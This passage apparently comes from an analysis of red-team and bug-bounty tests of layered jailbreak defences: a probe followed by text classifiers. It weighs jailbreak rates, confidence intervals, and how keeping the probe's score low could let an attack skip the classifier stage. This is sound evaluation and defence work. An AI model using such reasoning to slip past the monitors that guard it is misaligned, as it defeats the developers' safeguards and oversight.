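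Lack of access is a likely reason for the testers' limited success. They couldn't see how close a prompt had come to a threshold, and when a prompt failed, they might not know whether the model or a safeguard had stopped it. But no experiment has measured the effect of access alone by giving the same system to attackers with and without it. The guarded models also differed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has far more safety training than Vicuna, which answers many harmful requests once an attacker rephrases them.

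Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't describe a similar expert effort against the production system. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for that system in about 1,700 hours, but a well-funded group could still find one.

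Text classifiers can explain most of the production system's strength. The cascade of two text classifiers, which had no probe, allowed fewer than one serious jailbreak per 100,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the production system would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and the testers found one. If the two systems were equally strong, testers would find one or none about half the time. The 95% interval for the production system runs from 0.01 to 2.8 serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between the second and third tests.

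The human tests therefore don't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break, but they do provide some evidence about the probe as a first stage. A jailbreak that kept the probe's score low throughout would never have reached the text classifier, and would have succeeded if the model was willing to answer. The testers found only one serious jailbreak, so they can rarely have both kept the score low and got the model to answer for most of the eight questions.

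The probe had a much easier task than a detector that works alone, because it escalated about 5.5% of traffic. To evade it, an attacker had to lower the score much further than at a threshold that flags 0.1%. In the example with normally distributed scores, lowering the attack mean from 4 to 2 leaves a TPR of 14% at an FPR of 0.1%, but 66% at 5.5%. The testers never attacked the probe on its own at a strict threshold, where the adaptive attacks on other detectors suggest it would be weakest.
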